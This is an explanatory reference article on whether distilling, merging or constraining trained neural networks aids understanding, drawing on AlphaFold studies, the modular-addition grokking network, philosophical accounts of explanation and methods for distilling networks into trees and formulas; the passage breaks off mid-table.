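# Which operations on trained models, such as distilling, merging and constraining them, help us understand them?

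## What does it mean to operate on a trained model rather than inspect it?

A trained neural network is a long list of numbers that define a calculation. A computer has adjusted these numbers, example by example, until the calculation gives mostly correct outputs. Such networks often predict very well, but their predictions come without an explanation. Researchers usually look for one inside the network. They can also operate on the network by copying its behaviour into a smaller network or an equation, averaging it with another network, adding or removing the changes made by some further training, or forcing it to become simpler. Which of these operations improve our understanding is still mostly an open question.

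Michael Nielsen, a pioneer of quantum computing, raised this question in *Michael Nielsen*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview released on 7 April 2026. He and the host, Dwarkesh Patel, discussed AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of amino acids that form its chain. Patel wondered whether a model with about a hundred million adjustable numbers could be a scientific explanation in the way that general relativity is. Relativity comes down to a few equations, yet it accounts for things nobody designed it to explain, such as the slow turning of Mercury's orbit.

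Nielsen considered three answers to whether AlphaFold is an explanation. The conservative one is that it is a helpful model but not an explanation, because an explanation should cover a great deal with few free parameters, and AlphaFold has a huge number of them. The second is that AlphaFold isn't an explanation itself but perhaps contains many little explanations, which a kind of archaeology could dig out. The third, which interested him most, is that such models may be a new type of object, one that would deserve to count as an explanation of some sort because people can now perform actions on it, such as merging and distilling.

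He compared trained networks with very long equations. A physicist in 1920 whose calculation led to a hundred-page equation had to give up. With Mathematica, a program that manipulates algebraic expressions, a physicist can keep going and sometimes reach a simple answer. The hundred pages were only an intermediate state, and a trained network might be one too. But Mathematica applies rules that preserve equality, so the short answer is equivalent to the long expression. Distilling a network or averaging it with others produces a different function, which is not guaranteed to match the original where it matters.

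Nielsen did not claim that anyone has the equivalent of Mathematica for networks. When Patel objected that the same treatment of planetary data in 1500 might only have turned up more of Ptolemy's epicycles, Nielsen took this as support for his point that people don't really understand what to do with these models. "We don't have the verbs yet," he said. A verb here is an operation that someone can apply to a model and expect to understand more as a result.

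### What a trained network consists of

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, use a network small enough to write on one line. It predicts the mathematics grades of Portuguese pupils from facts about them:

m(x) = σ₃(W₃ σ₂(W₂ σ₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃)

Here x is the list of facts about one pupil. Each W is a table of numbers that multiplies the list, each b is a list of numbers to add, and each σ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of the W's and b's are the network's **weights**, or parameters, which stay fixed once training ends. The intermediate results, such as σ₁(W₁x + b₁), are the **activations**, and they differ from pupil to pupil. A researcher can read all of these numbers. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* points out that this is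 more information than any neuroscientist has about a brain, but it is still not an explanation.

The **loss** is a number that measures how wrong the outputs are; for the grades, it is the average squared difference between the predicted and real grades. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that lowers the loss. The choice of loss determines what the network approximates. The best possible predictor returns the average grade of pupils with the given attributes under squared error, and their median grade under absolute error. Designers can add a penalty for large weights, which pushes training towards simpler solutions.

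The **training distribution** is the range of inputs the network was trained on and how often each occurred. A low loss on this distribution is little evidence of a low loss on other inputs. For example, few of the Portuguese pupils scored below 8 out of 20 in Portuguese, and Freiesleben and colleagues warn that their estimate of the mathematics grade could be far off for those who did.

**Fine-tuning** trains an already trained network further, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset. It starts from the existing weights and keeps the network's layout. Each weight in the fine-tuned network therefore normally has a counterpart in the original, and one can subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones.

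Most current language models are transformers, and so are large parts of AlphaFold. A transformer takes in a sequence of word fragments or amino acids and keeps a list of numbers for each position. Its **attention** layers move information between positions. An attention layer computes two new lists for each position, a query q and a key k. It scores each pair of positions i and j as qᵢ·kⱼ/√d, where d is the length of these new lists. For each position i, it turns the scores into proportions that sum to one and passes information from the other positions to i in those proportions. The **MLP** (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. They multiply its list by one table of weights, apply a simple function like σ above, and multiply the result by a second table. A large transformer alternates the two kinds of layer dozens of times.

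### Reading a network and making something out of it

Inspection means examining a model's weights, activations or behaviour without producing a new model. An operation takes one or more trained models and produces a new model, an equation or a program.

*How is AI impacting science?* (Nielsen, 2023) describes a good example of inspection by Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder when the sum is divided by 113. At first the network memorised its examples and failed on other pairs. After much longer training it did vastly better on pairs not in its training data, and Nanda and Lieberum spent weeks reading the weights to find out what had changed. They found that the network represents the number x as a wave, e^(2πikx/113), and multiplies it by the corresponding wave for y, so that the exponents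 add. It then selects the answer z that makes e^(2πik(x+y−z)/113) as flat as possible, because the expression equals 1 for every whole number k when z is the remainder of x + y. Nobody had programmed this method or expected it. Inspection revealed the mechanism, the steps by which the network computes its output, without changing the network.

Suppose someone operates on that network instead, by feeding it all 12,769 possible pairs, recording its answers, and searching for the shortest program that reproduces them. If the network makes no mistakes, the program is a single line that adds the numbers and keeps the remainder. This line would teach the rule to a person who had never seen modular arithmetic. But it leaves out the waves that the network uses, so the operation recovers the rule behind the data without the mechanism.

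Researchers can also change an activation in the middle of a calculation to see what follows. This intervention lasts for one run and produces no new model, so it counts as inspection, whereas a lasting edit to the weights counts as an operation. Interventions provide stronger evidence than reading alone, but that evidence can be ambiguous. Quanta Magazine describes models in which switching off one part caused other parts to take over its function, and cases where researchers had strong evidence that a concept was located in one place but could still alter it by changing a different place.

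Inspection can also stop at behaviour. Nielsen's example is DeepMind's chess system AlphaZero. After analysts published its unusual habits, Magnus Carlsen, the world's top player, began advancing his h-pawn early much more often, and he lost no classical games in 2019. He plausibly took the h-pawn advance from AlphaZero, though that is a guess. We can't tell from the habit alone why the move is good.

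### The model and the world it was trained on

The one-line program for modular addition describes the arithmetic well but the network poorly. Learning about a phenomenon and learning about a model are different goals, which Freiesleben and colleagues call scientific inference and model audit. They complain that interpretability work keeps conflating the two.

The distinction between operating on a model and inspecting it hardly matters for a traditional model. An imaginary researcher in their paper first fits a straight line to the pupils' grades: predicted mathematics grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade minus its average). Each number in this equation describes something about pupils. For example, the 0.77 means that a pupil who is one point better in Portuguese tends to be about three quarters of a point better in mathematics. She then trains the three-layer network on all the available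 attributes, and the squared error on unseen pupils falls from 16.0 to 8.9. But no single weight in the network represents anything about pupils. A large value in W₁ may raise the predicted grade, lower it or have no effect, depending on all the other weights.

Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that such a network represents the world only as a whole. A researcher can still use the whole network's predictions to study how the two grades are related. The researcher averages the predictions over pupils who share a Portuguese grade, which approximates the true average for those pupils if the network was trained to minimize squared error. The result describes an association between the grades and doesn't show that one causes the other. Freiesleben and colleagues also call the analysis of single model elements hopeless, which now looks too strong if extended from single units to patterns across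 many units.

Nielsen told Patel that he did not know how far anyone had got in extracting explanations from AlphaFold. Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Two Stages of Folding*, had already done a fair amount of this with three comparable models, one of them OpenFold, a faithful reimplementation of AlphaFold 2. They copied activations from a protein containing a hairpin (two strands joined by a tight turn) into the model's run on a protein with helices in that place, then checked which shape the model predicted. The activations for individual amino acids could carry the hairpin over in early layers, and those for pairs of amino acids could do so in later layers. The researchers also found a direction in the activations, spread over many units, that encodes electric charge. Shifting the activations of two neighbouring helices towards opposite charges could make the models fold them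 into a hairpin, and shifting those of a hairpin's two strands towards the same charge moved the strands about 10 ångströms apart.

This is a small explanation of the kind Nielsen hoped for, but it explains the model rather than proteins. Biologists already knew that opposite charges help hold hairpins together. The altered structures also had low confidence scores, and the researchers could not find amino-acid sequences that would fold into them.

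Other findings about these models do not hold for real proteins. Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, replaced amino acids in 200 proteins with ones chosen to disrupt the structure, then gave the sequences to AlphaFold 3. With 40% of the chain replaced, AlphaFold 3 on average still predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins. They compared these predictions only with other predictions and did not make the mutants in a laboratory. For 15 proteins, however, earlier experiments had shown that certain mutations switch the fold, and AlphaFold 3 mostly kept the original shape for those too. Feldman and Skolnick (2026), in *AlphaInterp*, offer a likely reason. AlphaFold 3 relies on an alignment of related sequences from other organisms, and without it the average similarity between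 predicted and real structures fell from 0.94 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. They liken the system to an advanced method for recognising known folds.

The final shape also doesn't show how a protein folds into it. In *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022) compared the intermediate structures that prediction programs generate with experiments on 170 proteins. They tested whether the programs could predict if each protein folds in one concerted step or through intermediates. The programs beat chance, but none did significantly better than a classifier that used only the length of the chain. The test is hard because the training of a system like AlphaFold doesn't reward intermediate structures for resembling real stages of folding. George Rose and co-workers, quoted in the review *Many Ways Out*, compare structure prediction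 to skipping to the last scene of a film, which shows how the film ends but not why.

However, AlphaFold may well have learned some physics. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* reports that AlphaFold's scores track the measured strength with which proteins bind to one partner, LC8. The paper interprets this as a sign that AlphaFold has learned an energy function, though one that probably resembles nature's only near stable states. It is still hard to tell which of AlphaFold's regularities reflect physics and which are artifacts of the model.

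The same difficulty applies to operations on models. A small network that copied AlphaFold 3 perfectly would also copy its insensitivity to mutations, so it would help us understand AlphaFold 3 but mislead us about mutated proteins. A short formula that differed from AlphaFold 3 only on those proteins, and matched lab results there, would be more useful to a biologist but less useful to someone auditing the model. The table lists the main operations with their inputs and outputs. Judging whether an output provides either kind of understanding requires separate tests of range, intervention, control, repetition and use.

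| Operation | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Distil into rules or equations | A trained model and a set of inputs | An equation, a set of rules or a program that approximates the model's outputs |
| Distil into another network | A trained model (the teacher) and a set of inputs | A second network (the student) that reproduces the teacher's outputs |
| Average | Two or more trained networks with the same layout | One network, each weight being the mean of its counterparts: (W_A + W_B)/2 |
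| Add or subtract weight changes | A starting model and a fine-tuned version of it | The starting model with some multiple of the difference, W_tuned − W_start, added or taken away |
| Constrain | A model, during or after training, and a restriction, such as few non-zero weights | A model that meets the restriction, usually at some cost in accuracy |

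## When does a simpler version of a model amount to understanding?

Philosophers disagree about what understanding is, and their accounts lead to different conclusions about whether these operations help us understand a model. The network that adds two numbers modulo 113 is a convenient case for comparing their accounts, because we already understand the arithmetic and can concentrate on the network. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest analysis of it.

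A table of all 12,769 sums needs log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits per answer, or about 87,000 bits. The rule fits on one line: add the two numbers, and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more. Judging by the dimensions of its layers, the network has about 227,000 weights, nearly 18 for every entry in the table. At the usual 32 bits per weight, it takes up more than 80 times as much space as the table.

### The case for compression

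Knowledge can come in isolated pieces. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone can know that it is raining just by opening their eyes, without knowing why it is raining or when it will stop. Understanding seems harder to get, and it concerns how things fit together. A person who has memorised the modular addition table has 12,769 isolated pieces of knowledge. They give the same answers as a person who knows the rule, but they don't seem to understand modular addition.

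Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, argues that understanding consists in this difference. By his definition, one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate description. He describes a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire logic proof to save time in an exam. If the student had forgotten one step in the middle, he would have been lost, whereas a logician could have rebuilt the missing step from the proof's general strategy.

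Wilkenfeld measures compression by minimum description length, a quantity from statistics:

L(H) + L(D | H)

L(H) is the length of a hypothesis about the data, and L(D | H) is the length of the extra information needed to recover the data exactly. For a network that adds perfectly, the hypothesis is the rule for addition and L(D | H) is zero. If the network got 100 pairs wrong, a complete description of its answers would also need a list of exceptions. Each exception takes about 20 bits, enough to name the pair and the wrong answer, so the list would take about 2,000 bits, still far below 87,000. A researcher interested in arithmetic would ignore the list, but someone auditing the network might care more about the list than about the rule.

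Short descriptions also help with prediction. Measurements contain noise, and a curve with enough terms to pass close to every data point fits the noise as well as the pattern, so it predicts new points badly. Wilkenfeld considers better prediction a larger benefit of compression than saving space in memory.

Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher developed an older version of the idea, called unificationism, in the 1970s and 1980s. They held that science explains by deriving many phenomena from few principles. As Prasetya (2022) explains in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, Kitcher judges a set of argument patterns, which are templates with blanks, by how many phenomena it covers, how few patterns it needs and how strictly it limits what can fill the blanks. Newton's laws do well on all three criteria, because they cover planets, tides and projectiles with a handful of patterns whose blanks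 accept only quantities such as masses, positions and velocities. Aristotle's syllogisms are much less strict, because almost any name or predicate will fit their blanks. The rule for modular addition covers every pair with one pattern and accepts only whole numbers from 0 to 112.

The most economical description may be hard for anyone to use. Logicians can define "and", "or" and "not" in terms of a single connective, the Sheffer stroke, which means "not both". In an objection to unificationism, Paul Humphreys argued that the resulting system is more unified than ordinary logic but much worse for understanding. Wilkenfeld agrees, and replies that compression counts only if a human mind can unpack it.

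This reply saves the account, but only by making understanding depend partly on usability. One commentator suggested to Wilkenfeld that it depends entirely on usability, and that understanding is just useful knowledge. Wilkenfeld answers that understanding has to extend to new cases, so the ratio between what people store and what they can produce from it still matters. That seems right for the rule and the table, but it makes the length of a description only one part of understanding.

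### Consequences, changes and differences

Henk de Regt puts more weight on ability. He holds that people who understand a theory can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculation. Someone who understands addition modulo 113 sees at once that the order of the two numbers doesn't matter, and that raising either number by one raises the answer by one, except that an answer of 112 becomes 0. A person with only the table could confirm both facts, but only with thousands of look-ups.

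James Woodward connects explanation with questions about what would have happened if things had been different. If the modulus were 100 instead of 113, the rule would give the new answers immediately and the table would be useless. But the rule doesn't help answer questions about the network, such as what it would output if someone deleted half its neurons. Woodward's account is about causes, so it suits the network better than the arithmetic. Wilkenfeld observes that necessary truths have no causes. Nothing causes 100 + 20 to leave 7 modulo 113, but the weights cause the network to output 7.

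Michael Strevens holds that a good explanation keeps only the causes that made a difference. For example, Rasputin survived being poisoned and later died by drowning, so an explanation of his death leaves out the poison. An explanation of a network can leave out some of its parts for the same reason. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied has a connection that lets information bypass the MLP layer, and they found that setting this connection to zero left the accuracy unchanged. But when they set the attention heads to zero, the network did much worse than random guessing.

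### How the network adds

The transformer has four attention heads and 512 neurons in its MLP layer, and Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the pairs.

The waves mentioned earlier are pairs of cosines and sines. The network first turns each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. This places a on a circle, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares to a clock, where 1 follows 12 without any subtraction. At frequency k, adding 1 turns the hand by k/113 of a full circle, so 113 such steps always return it to its starting point. The network uses five of these clocks at once, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

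The attention and MLP layers then combine the positions of a and b to get the position of their sum. Nanda and colleagues describe this step with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For each candidate answer c, the last layer computes cos(w(a + b − c)) at each of the five frequencies w and adds the results. The network answers with the c that has the highest total. This is the correct answer, where all five cosines equal 1.

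One frequency could in principle distinguish the right answer from the wrong ones, but only by a tiny margin. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998. At k = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so the two frequencies together rule it out. The other frequencies lower the scores of wrong answers that these two leave high.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. When they deleted the part of the neurons' activations that carries the five frequencies to the output, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing. When they deleted everything except the five frequencies from the outputs, the loss fell by 70%. This simpler version therefore differs slightly from the network but does the arithmetic slightly better. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with short formulas, each using waves of one frequency, and the loss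 rose by only 3%.

Researchers still disagree about the middle step. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that similar networks often add the two points on the circle as vectors instead of adding their angles. But in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined trained networks of both supposed types and found nearly identical structures in their first MLP layer, where each neuron receives a wave in a plus a wave in b. They conclude that the angle-adding circuit is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. If they are right, Nanda and colleagues correctly described the waves that go in and the sum that comes out, but their account of the step in between needs correcting.

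It may seem that a sum of two waves can't be enough, since the identities require products. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) offers a proof that it is enough in a simple two-layer network. Each neuron has a frequency and two random phases, φ₁ and φ₂, and it computes

max(0, cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂))

For each candidate answer c, the neuron then multiplies this number by the weight cos(wc + φ₁ + φ₂). Averaged over the random phases, the resulting contribution to c is a positive constant times cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest at the correct answer. Replacing negative sums with zero therefore takes the place of multiplication. A single neuron's contribution can be far from this average, but the probability that the whole network answers correctly tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows.

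### How a penalty on large weights produced the waves

Nanda and colleagues trained the network with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step and so penalises large ones. The network memorised its examples during about the first 1,400 passes through the training data. Over the next 8,000 passes, it built up the wave method alongside the memorised answers, with little visible change in performance. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, it lost the memorised answers, and its accuracy on unseen pairs jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the memorised answers as noise that had been drowning out the general method.

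The penalty favours waves because memorising takes more weight for every additional example, while the wave method needs the same amount however many pairs there are. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also treats modular addition as a competition between a memorising and a generalising part of the network, though its claim that no other parts matter for the loss is a hypothesis.

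The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained never made the switch without weight decay or another restriction. Dropout, which turns off random neurons during training, also produced it, as long as the rate wasn't too high. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which tends to push many of them to zero, never did. Nanda and colleagues speculate that the wave method has to be spread across many neurons, which this penalty discourages. So whether a penalty for complexity leads to the general solution depends on how the penalty measures complexity. Other researchers have reported grokking without an explicit penalty, but Nanda and colleagues suspect that instabilities in training acted as a hidden one in those cases.

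### What a network computes and how it computes it

The one-line rule captures what the network computes but not how. Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* gives a similar example with two programs for factorials. One works recursively, turning 7! into 7 × 6! and so on, while the other keeps a running product. They give the same outputs through different steps.

Sullivan thinks the difference between such programs often doesn't matter. A climate scientist whose model uses factorials can explain a weather pattern without knowing which program computed them. She argues that the main obstacle to understanding the world through a model is link uncertainty, her term for a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's opacity.

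Sullivan illustrates this with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation before turning to neural networks. Two kinds of pieces sit on a checkerboard, and a piece moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated. The model showed how mild preferences could segregate a city, but not that they had segregated any real one. Evidence on that came many years later and was limited. It never mattered whether someone ran the model with coins or on a computer. The AlphaFold 3 predictions that barely changed when researchers replaced 40% of a protein are the kind of problem she has in mind, because seeing the model's internals more clearly would not make those predictions true of real proteins.

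Prasetya is more pessimistic about networks. He was replying to Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, who argue that complexity doesn't make a network less explainable, but his argument also bears on Sullivan's. He applies Kitcher's criteria to a network that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms. The network covers a narrow range of phenomena and, if its weights count as premises, uses a huge number of premises to do it. So it doesn't unify anything, and on Kitcher's account it therefore doesn't explain anything. More evidence linking the network to real breast tissue wouldn't reduce the number of premises.

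Both of them seem partly right about the modular-addition network. It has no link uncertainty, because anyone can check all 12,769 answers. But a person who had never met modular arithmetic could check every answer and understand no more than they would from the table, so evidence for the link is not enough for understanding. People already know the general procedure in Schelling's model and the factorial programs, and lack only the details of how it runs, whereas with a trained network they often want to find out the general procedure itself.

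But Prasetya says his verdict would change if the weights could be derived from a smaller set of principles. Such a set exists for modular addition, where the formulas in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* give every weight of a working network from a list of frequencies and random phases. So we can't conclude from a network's size alone that it is beyond explanation. It is unknown whether the weights of networks that grade mammograms or predict protein structures can be derived from a comparably small set of principles.

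### Why size is a poor guide

Compressing a model is not enough to understand it. Storing each weight of the modular-addition network in 8 bits instead of 32 makes the network four times smaller, but it still has 227,000 weights in the same arrangement, and nobody understands it any better. Wilkenfeld accepts that some compressions don't help, such as when someone memorizes a proof by using a shortcut for a few repeated symbols and learning the rest by heart.

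Harsher restrictions on the weights can fail too. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*, Li (2024) trained transformers to add modulo 113 with most weights limited to −1 and +1, or to −1, 0 and +1. Li hoped these coarse weights would produce a discrete method that people could read more easily, perhaps something like the one-line rule. Instead, the networks learned wave methods similar to the ordinary network's, with noisier patterns that were harder to read. This evidence comes from one toy task, and Li did not establish exactly which algorithm the networks used. Li also kept the input and output weights at full precision because the networks would not train otherwise.

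Compression, in the sense of making an explanation shorter than the thing it explains, is not necessary either. The account of the waves is much longer than the one-line rule, but it explains far more about the network. Researchers also use transcoders, which are networks that stand in for one layer of a language model and are usually wider than the layer they help explain. Similarly, in physics, explaining heat by the motions of molecules involves far more detail than the laws of thermodynamics do.

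Wilkenfeld responds that the explanation in a person's head is still simpler than the thing it explains. A physicist doesn't track each molecule, and a reader of Nanda and colleagues remembers five frequencies and some trigonometry, not 227,000 weights. This defence works only once we have decided what is being explained, because the wave account is shorter than a description of the network's weights but longer than a description of its input-output behaviour.

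Wilkenfeld's harder case is a single event. His six-year-old daughter understands why he came home late once he tells her that a meeting ran long, though this one fact compresses nothing. He replies that his definition only ranks people's understanding, and that his spouse, who knows what meetings are like, understands his lateness better than his daughter does. That may be right, but the daughter's understanding then comes from knowing a cause, as Woodward and Strevens would say.

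### Measuring agreement

Before asking whether a simplified model explains the original, one can measure how well it agrees with the original. Let f be the original model, g the simplified one and D a distribution of inputs. The expected disagreement between them is

Δ_D(f, g) = E_{x∼D}[d(f(x), g(x))]

Here d measures how much the two models' outputs differ on an input x, and E is the average over inputs drawn from D. **Fidelity** is high when Δ_D is low. If d is 1 for different answers and 0 for identical ones, Δ_D is the share of inputs on which the models disagree.

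A fidelity score means little unless its author states the distribution D, because the choice of D can decide the result. Suppose someone proposes that the network adds its two inputs without wrapping around. If they test this only on numbers up to 56, the sum never exceeds 112 and Δ_D is 0. If they test it only on numbers above 56, every sum is at least 114 and Δ_D is 1. Over all pairs, Δ_D is about 0.5.

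Even perfect fidelity on every possible input shows only that the outputs agree. For a network that makes no errors, the full table and the one-line rule both achieve it, so further tests are needed to distinguish them from each other and from an account of the mechanism.

### Five tests

None of the philosophers above proposes the following five tests. The list is this reference's own synthesis of what their accounts require.

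The **range** test is whether a result holds outside the training distribution. It draws on Kitcher's demand for wide coverage and on Wilkenfeld's point about noise. After 1,400 passes, the modular-addition network had only memorised its training pairs. It agreed with the one-line rule on all of them, so the memorisation could not be detected from those pairs but could be from the other 70%. On new inputs, a result must match the model if the goal is an audit and the world if the goal is scientific inference. A scientist therefore also needs the evidence Sullivan asks for, which links the model to the world.

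Woodward's account supports the **intervention** test, a test of whether the result predicts the effects of changes. The wave account correctly predicts that deleting the five frequencies ruins the network and that deleting the rest does no harm. The one-line rule predicts nothing about either deletion, but it does predict what happens when an input changes, which is enough for someone who wants to understand arithmetic.

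The **control** test also checks that a result fails where it should. Strevens's account requires this test, because a feature that appears whether or not the network has learned anything makes no difference to what it learned. Kitcher's demand for strict patterns supports it too. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, one can write any function of a number modulo p as a sum of waves, so describing a network's weights in terms of waves proves nothing in itself. This network is striking because so few waves suffice. Nanda and colleagues also trained a network without weight decay. It memorised its examples and never generalised, and their measure of dependence on waves did not rise.

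The **repetition** test is whether repeated training runs agree. Features that vary between runs while the behaviour stays the same are noise in Wilkenfeld's sense, and not difference-makers in Strevens's. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting weights. All of them used waves, but each relied on its own three or four frequencies; one used 40, 44 and 53. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces such choices to the random starting weights. So "the network adds by combining waves" passes the test, but "the network uses frequency 14" fails because it is true of only one network. Anyone applying the test has to specify how detailed the agreement must be. The dispute over adding angles or vectors is partly about whether two descriptions that look different describe the same method.

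Finally, the **use** test is whether someone can now do something new. It follows from de Regt's emphasis on ability and Wilkenfeld's requirement that understanding extend to new cases. Someone who knows about the waves can write down working weights without any training. Nanda and colleagues also used this knowledge to measure how well the network would do with only its key frequencies, which let them see the general method forming thousands of passes before accuracy on unseen pairs improved. However, they found those frequencies in the finished network, and they could not predict when accuracy would jump.

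## What does distilling a model into rules or equations show?

To distil a network into rules or equations, a researcher trains a second, readable model to imitate it. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020) calls the second model a white box because a person can follow its steps from input to output. The paper says this model is meant to identify the decision rules or inputs that influence the network's outputs.

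The researcher first chooses a class of readable models, such as all decision trees or all formulas built from a few arithmetic operations. They then run the network f on many inputs and record its outputs, which serve as labels in place of real measurements. Finally, they search the class for the model g that minimises

Δ_D(f, g) + λ·C(g)

Here Δ_D is the expected disagreement defined in the last section, C(g) is a measure of complexity, such as the number of nodes in a tree, and λ is the weight given to each unit of complexity. Suppose a tree with 7 nodes disagrees with the network on 4% of inputs, and a tree with 31 nodes disagrees on 1%. At λ = 0.001 the totals are 0.047 and 0.041, so the larger tree has the lower total. At λ = 0.002 they are 0.054 and 0.072, so the smaller tree does. The network does not determine which λ is right, so the researcher has to decide how much detail to keep.

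Vidal and Ferry (2026) explain in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that finding the exact minimum is NP-hard when the objective includes a complexity measure, such as the number of inputs used. This means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Modern solvers can still handle many practical cases. In other cases, programs find a good answer that is not necessarily the best, for example by growing a tree one question at a time.

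### Decision trees

A decision tree reaches a decision through a branching series of questions. In a tree for loans, the first question might be whether the applicant has a job, and the answer would determine whether the next is about savings or debts. A tree trained directly on data soon runs short of examples because each question divides those that remain. If every split is even, 1,000 examples leave about one per branch after ten questions. A trained network removes this shortage because it can label any number of new inputs.

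In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1995) used such queries in TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a tree to approximate a given network. They reported that the trees were accurate and comprehensible, and that they agreed closely with the networks they approximated.

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used a tree whose questions have graded answers. Each inner node i sends an input x down one branch with probability σ(β(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a large β makes the choice nearly all-or-nothing. Each leaf holds a fixed probability for each class. A tree distilled from a network generalised better than one trained directly on the data, but it was still less accurate than the network, according to *A Survey of Techniques All Classifiers Can Learn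 from Deep Networks* (2019). It is also less readable than the loan tree, because each question uses a weighted sum of all the inputs, which for an image means one weight per pixel.

These methods use only the network's outputs and ignore its weights. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, asked how much the weights can help when a network has in effect learned a decision tree. Without the weights, finding the tree is NP-hard, even if one can run the network on any input.

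His answer depends on a condition called the linear representation property. Let φ(x) be the list of all the network's activations on input x. Take a tree that first asks whether x₃ is true and then, if it is, whether x₈ is true. Its partial paths include "x₃", "x₃ and x₈" and "x₃ and not x₈". The condition requires that for every partial path S there are weights w_S, none of them too large, such that

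w_S·φ(x) = 1 if x satisfies S, and 0 otherwise.

If a weighted sum of the network's activations reveals whether an input has followed a given path through the tree, the algorithm can build the tree from the top. It first fits a weighted sum of activations to each individual condition and keeps the conditions for which the fit is good. It then extends each of these by one more condition and repeats the test. Boix-Adserà proves that a network can represent only a limited number of such combinations with small weights, so the list stays manageable. In a second phase, the algorithm assembles the paths it has kept into the tree that agrees best with the network. If all combinations of inputs are equally likely, the running time grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem. For other distributions, it can also double with each extra level of the tree.

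He tested the algorithm on networks trained to imitate random trees with 100 yes-or-no inputs. For trees five questions deep, there are about 2.5 billion possible paths, and the most thorough version of the search tested about 540,000 of them. Rounded to the nearest percent, the extracted tree was right on 100% of inputs in four of the five cases and 97% in the fifth. A much narrower search, with about 8,000 tests, gave trees that were right on only 69% to 81% of inputs.

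This is good evidence that the method can find a tree when there is one. But every network in the experiment had learned from a small tree, and Boix-Adserà says that many networks learn functions that no small tree can express. Reading a path from the activations also doesn't show that the network relies on it. A weighted sum of activations can capture information that the later layers ignore, so identifying the mechanism would still require altering the activations and checking whether the output changes.

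### From a graph network to a formula

Symbolic regression is the search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Programs for it often imitate natural selection by combining and mutating formulas at random and keeping those that are simple and accurate. The number of candidate formulas grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the search works for a handful of variables but not for hundreds.

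Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, used a network to divide the search for a formula into smaller searches. If the true law is one formula inside another, and each has a billion candidates, a direct search would have to cover 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ combinations. If a network first learns the two parts separately, two searches of a billion candidates each are enough.

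They began with simulated particles that attract or repel each other according to a known law. A graph network, which represents objects as points and their interactions as links, had to predict each particle's acceleration. It does this with two learned functions. The first, φᵉ, takes the properties of two particles and returns a list of numbers called a message. The second, φᵛ, takes a particle's own properties and the sum of its incoming messages:

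predicted acceleration of i = φᵛ(vᵢ, Σⱼ φᵉ(vᵢ, vⱼ))

This layout resembles Newtonian mechanics, in which the forces on a body add up and the total determines its acceleration. But a message can have 100 components, while a force in a plane has two, so the network can spread the force across its messages in ways nobody can read. To push unneeded components towards zero, Cranmer and colleagues added 0.01 times the average absolute size of the message components to the loss. They also argue mathematically that if a message has only as many components as the force, and the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles, the messages must be a linear transformation of the forces, such as a rotation.

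The penalty worked almost perfectly for springs in two dimensions. The true forces explained 3% of the variation in the two most variable message components without the penalty, and 100% with it. The penalty made the network readable with little change in accuracy, as the test error was 0.047 without it and 0.045 with it. A researcher who had only the unpenalised network would have found little to fit a formula to. The penalty failed for electrically charged particles, where the true forces explained less than 1% of the variation. Limiting the messages to the same number of components as the force raised that share to about 95% in two dimensions and 98% in three.

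The next step was to record 5,000 values of the most active message component, together with the particles' masses, charges and separations, and to run symbolic regression on them. The program returns the best formula at each level of complexity, which is roughly a count of the symbols. For a force that falls off as 1/r, three successive candidates were:

| Formula for the message | Complexity | Average error |
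|---|---|---|
| (10.7Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² | 14 | 2.48 |
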